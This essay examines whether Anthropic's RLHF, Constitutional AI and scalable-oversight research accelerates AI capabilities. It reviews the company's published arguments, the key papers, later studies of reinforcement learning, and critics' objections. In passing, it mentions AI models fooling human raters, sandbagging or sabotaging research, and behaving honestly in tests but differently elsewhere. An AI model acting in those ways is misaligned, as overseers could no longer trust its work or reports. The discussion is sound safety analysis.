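# Anthropic's view on whether its oversight and RLHF research speeds up AI capabilities

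## What Anthropic says about safety research and capabilities

Research meant to make AI safe can also make AI systems more capable or help companies develop them faster. These gains are called capability spillover. For example, training a language model to do what people ask makes it easier to control, but it also makes it a better product, and the revenue helps pay for a larger successor.

The issue is awkward for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. It is also a public benefit corporation, which, according to its *Public Benefit Report*, requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the wider public. But it also sells some of the most capable models in the world. Its stock market launch on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott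 and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #86* (2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a critic of the company.

Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The preference model can score any number of answers that no person has read, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide training on many more answers.

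Scalable oversight extends this idea with methods, usually AI-assisted, for supervising AI on work that people cannot judge well or often enough alone. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists several ways ordinary human feedback could fail. People may not know enough to give accurate feedback, the AI may fool them into rewarding misleading advice, or judging correctly may take more effort than they can spend on every answer. Anthropic proposes having AI systems partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them, and it counts RLHF as an early step in that direction.

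*Core Views*, which the company published on 8 March 2023, is also where it sets out its position on spillover.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's argument begins with a forecast. It expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It thought its general picture of rapid progress and very large effects was more likely than not to be right, but admitted that its own work on AI might bias it. It wrote that it might prefer a slower transition but had to prepare for the one it anticipated. The argument depends heavily on this forecast, because if AI will advance quickly whatever one careful company does, that company's effect on the pace matters less than its contribution to safety. Its effect on the pace matters more if that pace isn't already settled.

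Anthropic holds that safety research makes progress mainly through experiments, and that reasoning about AI without them has a mixed record. For example, theorists long feared that neural networks might get stuck in bad solutions during training, but this turned out to be a much smaller problem than they expected. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, came as a surprise.

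Anthropic grants that a preference for experiments does not by itself require the largest models, since researchers might learn what they need from small ones. It rejects that possibility because it believes large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow. It then gives four more specific reasons.

Anthropic forecasts that many of the most serious dangers "might only arise" in systems near human level, and says that researchers can hardly work on those dangers without such systems.

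Another claim is that many safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic gives two examples, Constitutional AI and debate. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises, revises and ranks answers by written principles, and these AI judgements replace human labels of harm. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Both methods need a model that can produce useful criticism, so the claim seems plausible. It is also the easiest of the four to check, because anyone with models of several sizes can compare how well the methods work on each, and Anthropic's early papers contain some of the results.

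The company also wants to know how safety methods and model properties change with scale, since the models it worries about are future ones. That is a sound reason to experiment on models of different sizes, though how close the largest must be to the frontier is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's last reason is that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce compelling evidence of the danger, which the company expects can come only from work on large models.

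None of this yet shows that a safety group must build such models itself. It could use another company's models through an API, the interface that lets outside customers send a model text and get text back. Anthropic argues in a footnote that work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning needs more than API access, and concludes that it must develop AI systems internally. The technical claim is right for an ordinary text interface, because interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations and the other two kinds of work change its parameters. But this shows only that Anthropic needs the parameters and the means to train them, and building its own models is one way to get both.

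Anthropic says it faces "a difficult trade-off". It says it must make every effort to avoid a scenario in which "safety-motivated research accelerates ...". But it also says too much caution would confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier and dramatically slow research it considers vital. It adds that doing safety research is not enough, because somebody must also build an institution with the knowledge to put the latest safety results into real systems quickly.

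This is the central judgement in the document, and Anthropic describes the matter as "a balancing act". It gives no numerical estimate of the harm from acceleration or the harm from falling behind, and no rule for how much of one it would accept to avoid the other. A reader could accept all four reasons for studying large models and still reach the opposite conclusion.

### Three kinds of research

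Anthropic sorts its projects into three categories to show which ones risk accelerating AI capabilities. One is "capabilities" research, which aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task and includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic says it generally does not publish this work because it does not want to speed up the field.

"Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It includes RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate and automated red-teaming, in which AI generates the problem inputs that a model must learn to handle well. Anthropic says such methods are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", but don't have to be, since a new method might be inefficient or become useful only once models improve.

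"Alignment science" is research into whether models are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether their success will carry over to stronger models. It includes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, and influence functions, which trace a model's outputs back to its training data. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a "blue team" that builds defences and alignment science to a "red team" that looks for holes in them.

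The distinction between capabilities and alignment capabilities depends on the researchers' goals, and the techniques can be the same. Anthropic classifies better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities work, but RLHF uses reinforcement learning, so a more efficient algorithm would help with both. The goal of helpfulness makes the distinction even less clear, because a model that answers questions better is more helpful, and most customers would also call it more capable.

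Scalable oversight also does not fit entirely into one category. Most of the oversight methods Anthropic lists, such as extensions of Constitutional AI and debate between AI systems, are ways of training models. But the list also includes tests that models write for other models, which fall under alignment science.

Anthropic has more or less kept its 2023 categories, under plainer names. In November 2026, its *Alignment* team page divided the work into "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight", although oversight is now grouped with evaluation.

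### Why Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research

People in AI safety often argue about whether developing RLHF was really safety research, since it also makes money. Anthropic says it was, and gives three reasons.

The first is that later safety methods grew out of RLHF. Anthropic says that its work on Constitutional AI, AI-generated evaluations, automated red-teaming and debate would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF. Constitutional AI clearly derives from RLHF, because it keeps the preference model and the reinforcement learning and changes where the judgements of harm come from. "Would not have been possible" is a stronger, counterfactual claim. Debate in particular can be described without mentioning RLHF, so its dependence on RLHF must lie in the practical work of training the models.

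Anthropic's next reason is that alignment training makes AI systems able to assist with alignment research by making them more honest and more corrigible (willing to accept correction from people). Researchers can at least partly test whether training has this effect, but a model might behave honestly in tests and differently elsewhere. Anthropic stressed on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that if models have motives to sabotage research or hold back effort, their developers either lose the use of their best tools or trust them foolishly. This makes trustworthy models more valuable for safety research, but RLHF supports Anthropic's argument only to the extent that it produces honesty that lasts outside training.

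The third reason is about incentives. If iterative alignment research makes models more valuable to people, other developers may invest more in making their own models safer and in looking for safety failures. Anthropic hedges this prediction about how companies behave with "may". In this argument, the commercial gain that RLHF is usually criticized for produces the safety benefit, because developers would not have this reason to adopt RLHF if it had no economic value.

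All three of Anthropic's reasons concern whether RLHF counts as safety research. They leave open how much it sped up AI, since work can lay the foundation for better safety methods and still hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

Elsewhere in *Core Views*, Anthropic comes closer to saying that its alignment work speeds up AI progress. It says progress might be especially swift because of feedback loops in which advanced AI helps to develop AI. It sees the beginnings of this already in code models that make AI researchers more productive and in "Constitutional AI reducing our dependence on human feedback". So a method that Anthropic classes as alignment work is also, by its own account, an early case of AI taking over part of AI development. Collecting human labels takes time and money, so a developer who needs fewer of them can train the next model more cheaply.

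Anthropic's other concession is that, if AI safety turns out to be easy, it expects its alignment work to "speed the pace at which advanced AI can have genuinely beneficial uses". In these optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures. Anthropic also describes intermediate scenarios, where catastrophe is possible but avoidable with enough work, and pessimistic ones, where safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

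Anthropic admits to a speed-up only in the case where it would do little harm, and makes no comparable estimate for cases where it would do more. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and says it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has good evidence otherwise. If developers cannot tell which scenario they are in, they cannot know in advance how harmful a speed-up would be.

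### How later Anthropic texts treat the argument

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, restated the case for access in *The Checklist* (2024), which sets out what he thought the company would have to get right. The view is his own, and he says most colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. For the period before AI can do any job a person can do remotely, he calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He thinks Anthropic would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of computing power, had a training run fail or missed a paradigm shift.

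Bowman also makes scalable oversight the "central pillar" of alignment training for the first such systems. He wants alignment methods that are efficient and general enough for broad deployment, partly to keep the company commercially viable, whereas *Core Views* allowed that such methods might have no economic value. He gives much less space to the worry about acceleration. In *The Checklist* he expects AI-assisted research to speed up both capabilities and safety, but avoiding a speed-up in capabilities is not among his goals.

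*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the long statement of values that Anthropic uses in training its models, gives a different version of the argument. Askell and colleagues call the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They link to *Core Views*, but the emphasis has changed. In 2023 the main reason for being at the frontier was that safety researchers needed large models to study. Here the main reason is that someone less careful would otherwise hold the position, a claim about competitors that would hold even if small models were enough for research. Commercial success has also become an explicit part of the argument, since it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry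 norms. Near the end, Askell and colleagues concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

Anthropic drops the argument in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In the version of 5 May 2026, it neither defends frontier research nor discusses spillover. It does, however, now treat the feedback loop as a planning assumption. Anthropic thought it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in several fields, including AI itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is its core business plan.

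Anthropic revised the roadmap on 19 October 2026 to say that policies against dangerous deployment might need an added element on the pace of research, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the old trade-off more frankly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* than *Core Views* had. He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practice with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He treats acceleration as a known drawback of leading, whereas in 2023 the company's position was that it had to make every effort to avoid it.

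Amodei says that Anthropic's theory of change has not changed, and he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he now thinks developers must slow the pace enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November.

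## What Anthropic's RLHF and Constitutional AI papers found

Much of Anthropic's case in *Core Views* for RLHF and for large models rests on three papers its researchers published in the preceding fifteen months. These papers are now dated, since their largest model had only 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns during training).

People tend to group three kinds of gain together as "capabilities". Alignment training might give a model a new ability. It might instead help the model make better use of an ability it already has, for example by getting it to answer a question instead of following it with more questions. Or it might make development cheaper, so that the next model arrives sooner, without making the current model more able.

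### Prompting, the first attempt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested one of the simplest alignment methods, which is to prompt a model without changing its parameters. They wrote fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each input to the model. They tested this prompt on models of different sizes to see whether it caused an "alignment tax", a loss of general performance.

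On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but noticeably improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly reduced performance at every model size. Askell and colleagues concluded that modest interventions do not compromise large models, but warned that more intensive ones might.

Part of the paper compares ways of teaching models to tell good answers from bad, and finds that learning from ranked preferences works much better than imitating good examples. The researchers acknowledged that such comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety", but argued that making AI systems safer requires understanding how and why they work. Any developer who reads the paper can skip the experiments, which makes development cheaper.

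### How RLHF works

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved from prompting to training. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task, and at every turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers counted as the worse one. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

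The preference model learns from these comparisons to give every reply a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, writes replies to a large stock of prompts, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards replies that earn a higher reward:

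r_total = r_PM − λ_KL × D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

Here r_PM is the preference model's score. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have drifted from those of the starting model, policy₀, and λ_KL sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty can be useful because the preference model is less reliable on unfamiliar replies, and a policy that drifts far enough may find replies that score well but that people would dislike. In this experiment the penalty had little effect, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They set λ_KL at 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point.

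To compare the finished models, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two at once and choose the replies they preferred, then converted those choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. People should prefer the replies of a model that leads by Δ points in a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of comparisons, or 64% for a 100-point lead.

An Elo score measures what crowdworkers like, which is not quite the same as ability. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work. They chose the best model's replies over those of professional writers about 57% of the time, yet one of these models insisted to an Anthropic researcher that five is greater than seven.

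### The alignment tax and the alignment bonus

Bai and colleagues tested general ability with standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, story completion and trivia. RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, severely in some cases. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on zero-shot tests, where the model is given only the question, and left them about the same on few-shot tests, where it is first given some worked examples. They called this an "alignment bonus". The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which RLHF did not help even the large models.

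The gain from RLHF mostly disappeared when the tests included worked examples, which show a model what sort of answer the tester wants. If RLHF had taught the models new facts or better reasoning, the gain should have remained. The most likely explanation is that RLHF and worked examples have much the same effect. RLHF only partly replaced the examples, though. Bai and colleagues remarked that a truly helpful model should score as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them, and that their models were very far from that.

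The coding experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took models that they had already trained on Python code and gave them ordinary RLHF, using conversations that contained almost no code. The large models then did better on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes a Python function from a description. Training in helpful conversation had modestly improved a valuable skill that the crowdworkers never taught. But the same code model without RLHF did slightly better still when prompted with a few sample conversations that included a couple of coding examples. Those examples can hardly have taught the model to program, so the ability must have been there already.

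Better use of a model's existing abilities can still make it much more useful. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF improved helpfulness and harmlessness "by a huge margin" compared with making models larger. A company that wanted a more useful assistant could therefore buy human comparisons of model responses instead of much more computing power.

The paper also contains some evidence for Anthropic's claim that safety research needs large models. Researchers who had worked only with small models would have concluded that alignment training damages performance, and Bai and colleagues suggest that models near the state of the art may have been necessary to learn otherwise. But alignment training already improved performance at 13 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of their largest model, and they mention two similar projects that used models somewhat larger than any of theirs. The finding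 therefore needed a fairly large model, but not one at the frontier. Even the threshold of 10 billion parameters may be specific to this experiment, because nearly all the human comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited large models better.

### Alignment as "just another capability"

Bai and colleagues did not find the bonus very surprising. "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", they wrote. Larger models are more capable in general, learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less of what they knew, so developers can add good behaviour as they add summarising or coding. They saw this as good news because, if alignment training doesn't make models less capable and makes them easier to deploy, developers have little reason to release models without it.

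If aligned behaviour is a capability, the line that *Core Views* draws between capabilities research and alignment training becomes even harder to maintain. This concern is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. Arguably, nobody fears a model's ability to decline a dangerous request, but Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were easier to use for harmful ends.

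The sentence is also limited to behaviour, and the researchers worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to replace human judgements of harm, partly because the earlier assistant had become evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded it for refusing harmful requests, and it often refused merely controversial ones too.

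The method starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. The researchers then ask the model to identify how its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they ask it to remove the harmful content, and the revised reply advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The original request and the revised reply form a training example.

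The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, each consisting of a request for criticism and a request for revision. They used 182,831 "red-team" prompts, designed to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of these and a model generated the rest. The model being trained criticized and revised its reply to each prompt four times, using a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful.

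In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each red-team prompt, and an AI called the feedback model ranks them. The feedback model receives the conversation, the two replies as options A and B, and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. Under one principle, the better reply is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the training label for the preference model. If it gives A a probability of 75%, for example, the preference model is trained to predict a 75% chance that A is the better reply.

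This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harm, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single preference model. The reinforcement learning then worked the same way as in RLHF.

### What Constitutional AI improved

Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback alone. They were slightly less helpful, but they were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections to a harmful request.

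The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The RLHF models used for comparison had been trained on older data, collected without that instruction, in which crowdworkers often preferred evasive replies. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a changed view of what a good refusal looks like, which human labellers could also have taught.

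The Constitutional AI paper reports how helpful and harmful the models were, and how well models can judge helpfulness and harmfulness. Unlike the RLHF paper, it doesn't include benchmarks of general ability, so its results don't show whether the method lowers that ability (an alignment tax) or raises it (a bonus).

The Constitutional AI paper does show a way to develop models with less human labeling. Developers who rely on human labels must collect new ones whenever the objective changes. With Constitutional AI, they can rewrite a principle and run the process again, and Bai and colleagues gave this shorter iteration time as one reason for the work. They expected the same technique to alter a model's tone, style or persona. They also expected AI feedback to automate the repeated rounds of training that the RLHF researchers had run roughly weekly with crowdworkers. However, people still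 supplied all the helpfulness labels, and the model that wrote the critiques had already been trained on human feedback through RLHF.

The evidence is mixed on whether Constitutional AI needs large models, though the method seems to depend more on a model's ability to compare replies than on its ability to critique them. Larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human labels. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate, but its revisions were still generally less harmful, and skipping the critique made little difference at that size.

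Bai and colleagues warned that a technique that makes it easier to train models to behave as their creators intend also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". The first stage is especially accessible because it requires no reinforcement learning. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Using less feedback speeds up the work, but it also reduces oversight, since labelling at least meant that people read many of a model's replies before its release.

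### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Bai and colleagues wondered whether RLHF training taught the model new skills or only focused it on some of its existing behaviours, a question they called subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". During training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of D_KL, the divergence of the trained model from the starting one. A small change to the policy would produce this pattern. If the change has size δ, the divergence grows as δ², while the reward grows as δ because the starting model was not already at a maximum of the reward. The reward therefore grows as √D_KL. Bai and colleagues noted that this resembles drawing many replies from the original model and keeping the best, and they tentatively suggested treating gains in this range as existing behaviour.

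Researchers have recently studied the same question mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the preference model with a check on the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Results from this method are therefore only indirect evidence about RLHF. Still, if rewarding correct answers adds little new ability, rewarding answers that people like probably adds no more.

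Researchers usually test for new ability by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes succeeds, training has only made success more frequent. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that the original models overtake the trained ones once both get hundreds of attempts. Yang also compared 20 trained models with their originals on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up.

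Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where the gain comes from. On 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token (a word or part of one) wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning itself, though the effect of training isn't trivial, because a few tokens can redirect a whole solution.

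The same seems to hold for facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made correct answers to trivia questions much more likely within a few attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

Other researchers do find new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple steps a model has mastered into new chains of reasoning. Ordinary training struggles with problems the model never solves, because there are no successes to reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewarding each correct step got around this and in one case raised the success rate above 90%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability produced more consistent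 gains than ordinary training when the model had 256 attempts at each problem.

These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, and it goes further when developers supply extra information or train for longer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports both points. The original model could solve all 29 problems that training had "fixed" when given 64 attempts at each, but sustained training also brought a modest real improvement in reasoning. Yang's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used much smaller ones, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to the long training runs of frontier companies.

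RLHF as Anthropic practised it in 2022 is best described as improving how models used abilities they already had. That gain still matters, because a model that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts is of little use to a customer who can't tell which attempt is right. A model that gives the right answer on the first attempt is a much better product.

AI feedback has spread well beyond judgements of harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "hybrid" verifiers that run tests on a model's output and then ask a learned judge to evaluate its style, explanation or safety. Anthropic still trains its models with a written constitution. Developers no longer need human labels for answers that a program can check, and an AI judge can supply many of the labels that people used to give for other answers. Both methods reduce the need for human labels in safety training and in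 any other kind of training.

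## The critics' case and the replies

RLHF seems mainly to have helped models use abilities they already had. Critics say even this did harm, because it made models usable enough that people pay for them, and that revenue helps fund the next model.

### RLHF and the money behind AI

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of RLHF research, which he had worked on at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model from 2020.

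An earlier OpenAI experiment makes his view plausible. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training therefore improved ratings more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But InstructGPT learned to imitate answers written by people before it was trained with RLHF, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from RLHF.

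Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time. OpenAI had released one model tuned by imitation and a later one tuned with RLHF, and he thought the difference between them was modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it was profitable.

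In February Habryka pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and he thought it behaved too badly to be a viable product. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may also have differed in their training data.

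The two men came somewhat closer when they put numbers on the effect. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google. An extra $10 billion would increase that by 2–5%, and if progress were proportional to spending, one year of that increase would bring future AI forward by about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for a single year's increase, which makes sense if extra money has diminishing returns. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

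Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment, and might speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He argued that more competitors would also make regulation harder, and that a count of weeks doesn't fully capture that harm.

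Both men were guessing soon after the event. The $10 billion looks small now that Anthropic's stock market launch alone has raised eight times as much, but that growth doesn't show how much of today's investment RLHF caused.

This evidence concerns OpenAI, and only part of it applies to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017. He helped start this line of research by persuading Christiano to use real human feedback instead of simulated feedback in the first experiment. But OpenAI was already selling access to InstructGPT models when Anthropic published its main RLHF paper in April 2022, so that paper can hardly have been what made RLHF commercially attractive. The objection fits Constitutional AI better, because that method was newer and reduced the need for human labels.

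Christiano also conceded that the main argument for harm, in his view, was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all, with or without RLHF. This concession matters more for Anthropic than for his own work.

### Scalable oversight as "late-stage capabilities"

Once models surpass the people who label their answers, a lack of good feedback could slow AI progress, and scalable oversight may remove that obstacle. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the view that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work.

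Anthropic lists the argument that oversight research speeds up AI capabilities among the "dubious" intuitive arguments for and against it, along with the opposing claim that nobody can supervise superhuman AI without oversight research. It considers such verbal arguments unreliable and proposes measuring the overlap between safety and capabilities instead.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated their first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse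 on safety. For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and they counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with an AI as judge | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
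| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues treat the first two as alignment benchmarks and the next two as oversight benchmarks. They conclude that a developer could score better on all four by training a larger model, then present the higher scores as progress on safety. Their argument is convincing for the alignment benchmarks, which reward whatever answers the judge likes. The sycophancy result shows that some safety problems get worse as models become more capable, so reducing them takes separate work.

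The conclusion is weaker for oversight. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY to test whether people, with help, can get reliable answers to questions that are too hard for them alone. A model's own score on those questions doesn't measure that. The correlation between capability and scores on alignment tests also doesn't show that alignment training made models more capable.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) supports the objection better. In its experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, using methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and closed 97%. Their best method also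 closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding.

This research succeeds when a strong model performs well despite poor supervision, which any developer would want. Anthropic can reply that people who oversee superhuman AI will need the same thing, and that it never claimed such research had no commercial value. Both points are fair, but they imply that the research advances both safety and capabilities. Whether it is worth doing then depends on how much it contributes to each.

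### Surprises as a reason to stop

Anthropic's case for working at the frontier rests partly on the belief that large models can change suddenly as they grow. When Anthropic posted a summary of *Core Views* on LessWrong, one commenter used the same belief to argue against further scaling. The commenter cited an Anthropic paper in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers jumps from near zero to 80% when a model gets slightly larger, and argued that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear either. In the commenter's view, a prudent developer would stop scaling, study how GPT-4's abilities arose from GPT-3's, and show that it can understand and control its existing models before building larger ones.

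The same commenter criticized Anthropic's plan to prepare for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios at once. If alignment is easy, scaling up is fairly safe. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic still wants frontier models so that it can gather evidence and sound the alarm. The commenter objected that the company therefore reaches the same decision in every case, and that building a model to prove it is dangerous comes close to causing the disaster. Another commenter pointed out that if developers' estimates of how hard alignment is contain random errors, those who underestimate it will be the most willing to scale.

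In the same discussion, an Anthropic staff member agreed that abrupt changes in safety are very possible, but said that those observed so far as models grew had mostly happened over roughly tenfold increases in computing power. A developer that increases computing power in smaller steps might therefore get some warning. But some changes happen quickly during training, and the staff member didn't rule out extremely abrupt ones.

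A staff member replied that the company's average view was close to an even spread across the scenarios, and called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". The staff member added that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence that this scenario is false. Simple methods such as RLHF are useful even in the pessimistic scenario. The danger there is that they appear to work and then fail, and researchers need models trained with these methods to study that failure.

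That is a good reason to apply RLHF to existing models, but a much weaker one for training larger models. It also doesn't answer the complaint about scenarios, because it specifies no result that would make Anthropic stop. A stopping rule set in advance would answer that complaint, and *Core Views* announced plans for public commitments to build models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards.

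Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of notes last updated in April 2023, that *Core Views* doesn't discuss the company's incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. He also saw no explanation of why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

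His second complaint is slightly unfair, since *Core Views* does suggest that commercially useful alignment methods may draw competitors into safety research. His first complaint has become stronger, because Anthropic has since made commercial success an explicit part of its strategy and now has public shareholders.

### AI models as researchers

Anthropic argues that alignment training produces models that can help with alignment research. But a model that can design an experiment, write the code and report the result honestly is just as useful to people trying to make the next model more capable. The benefit to safety depends on which kind of research the model speeds up more.

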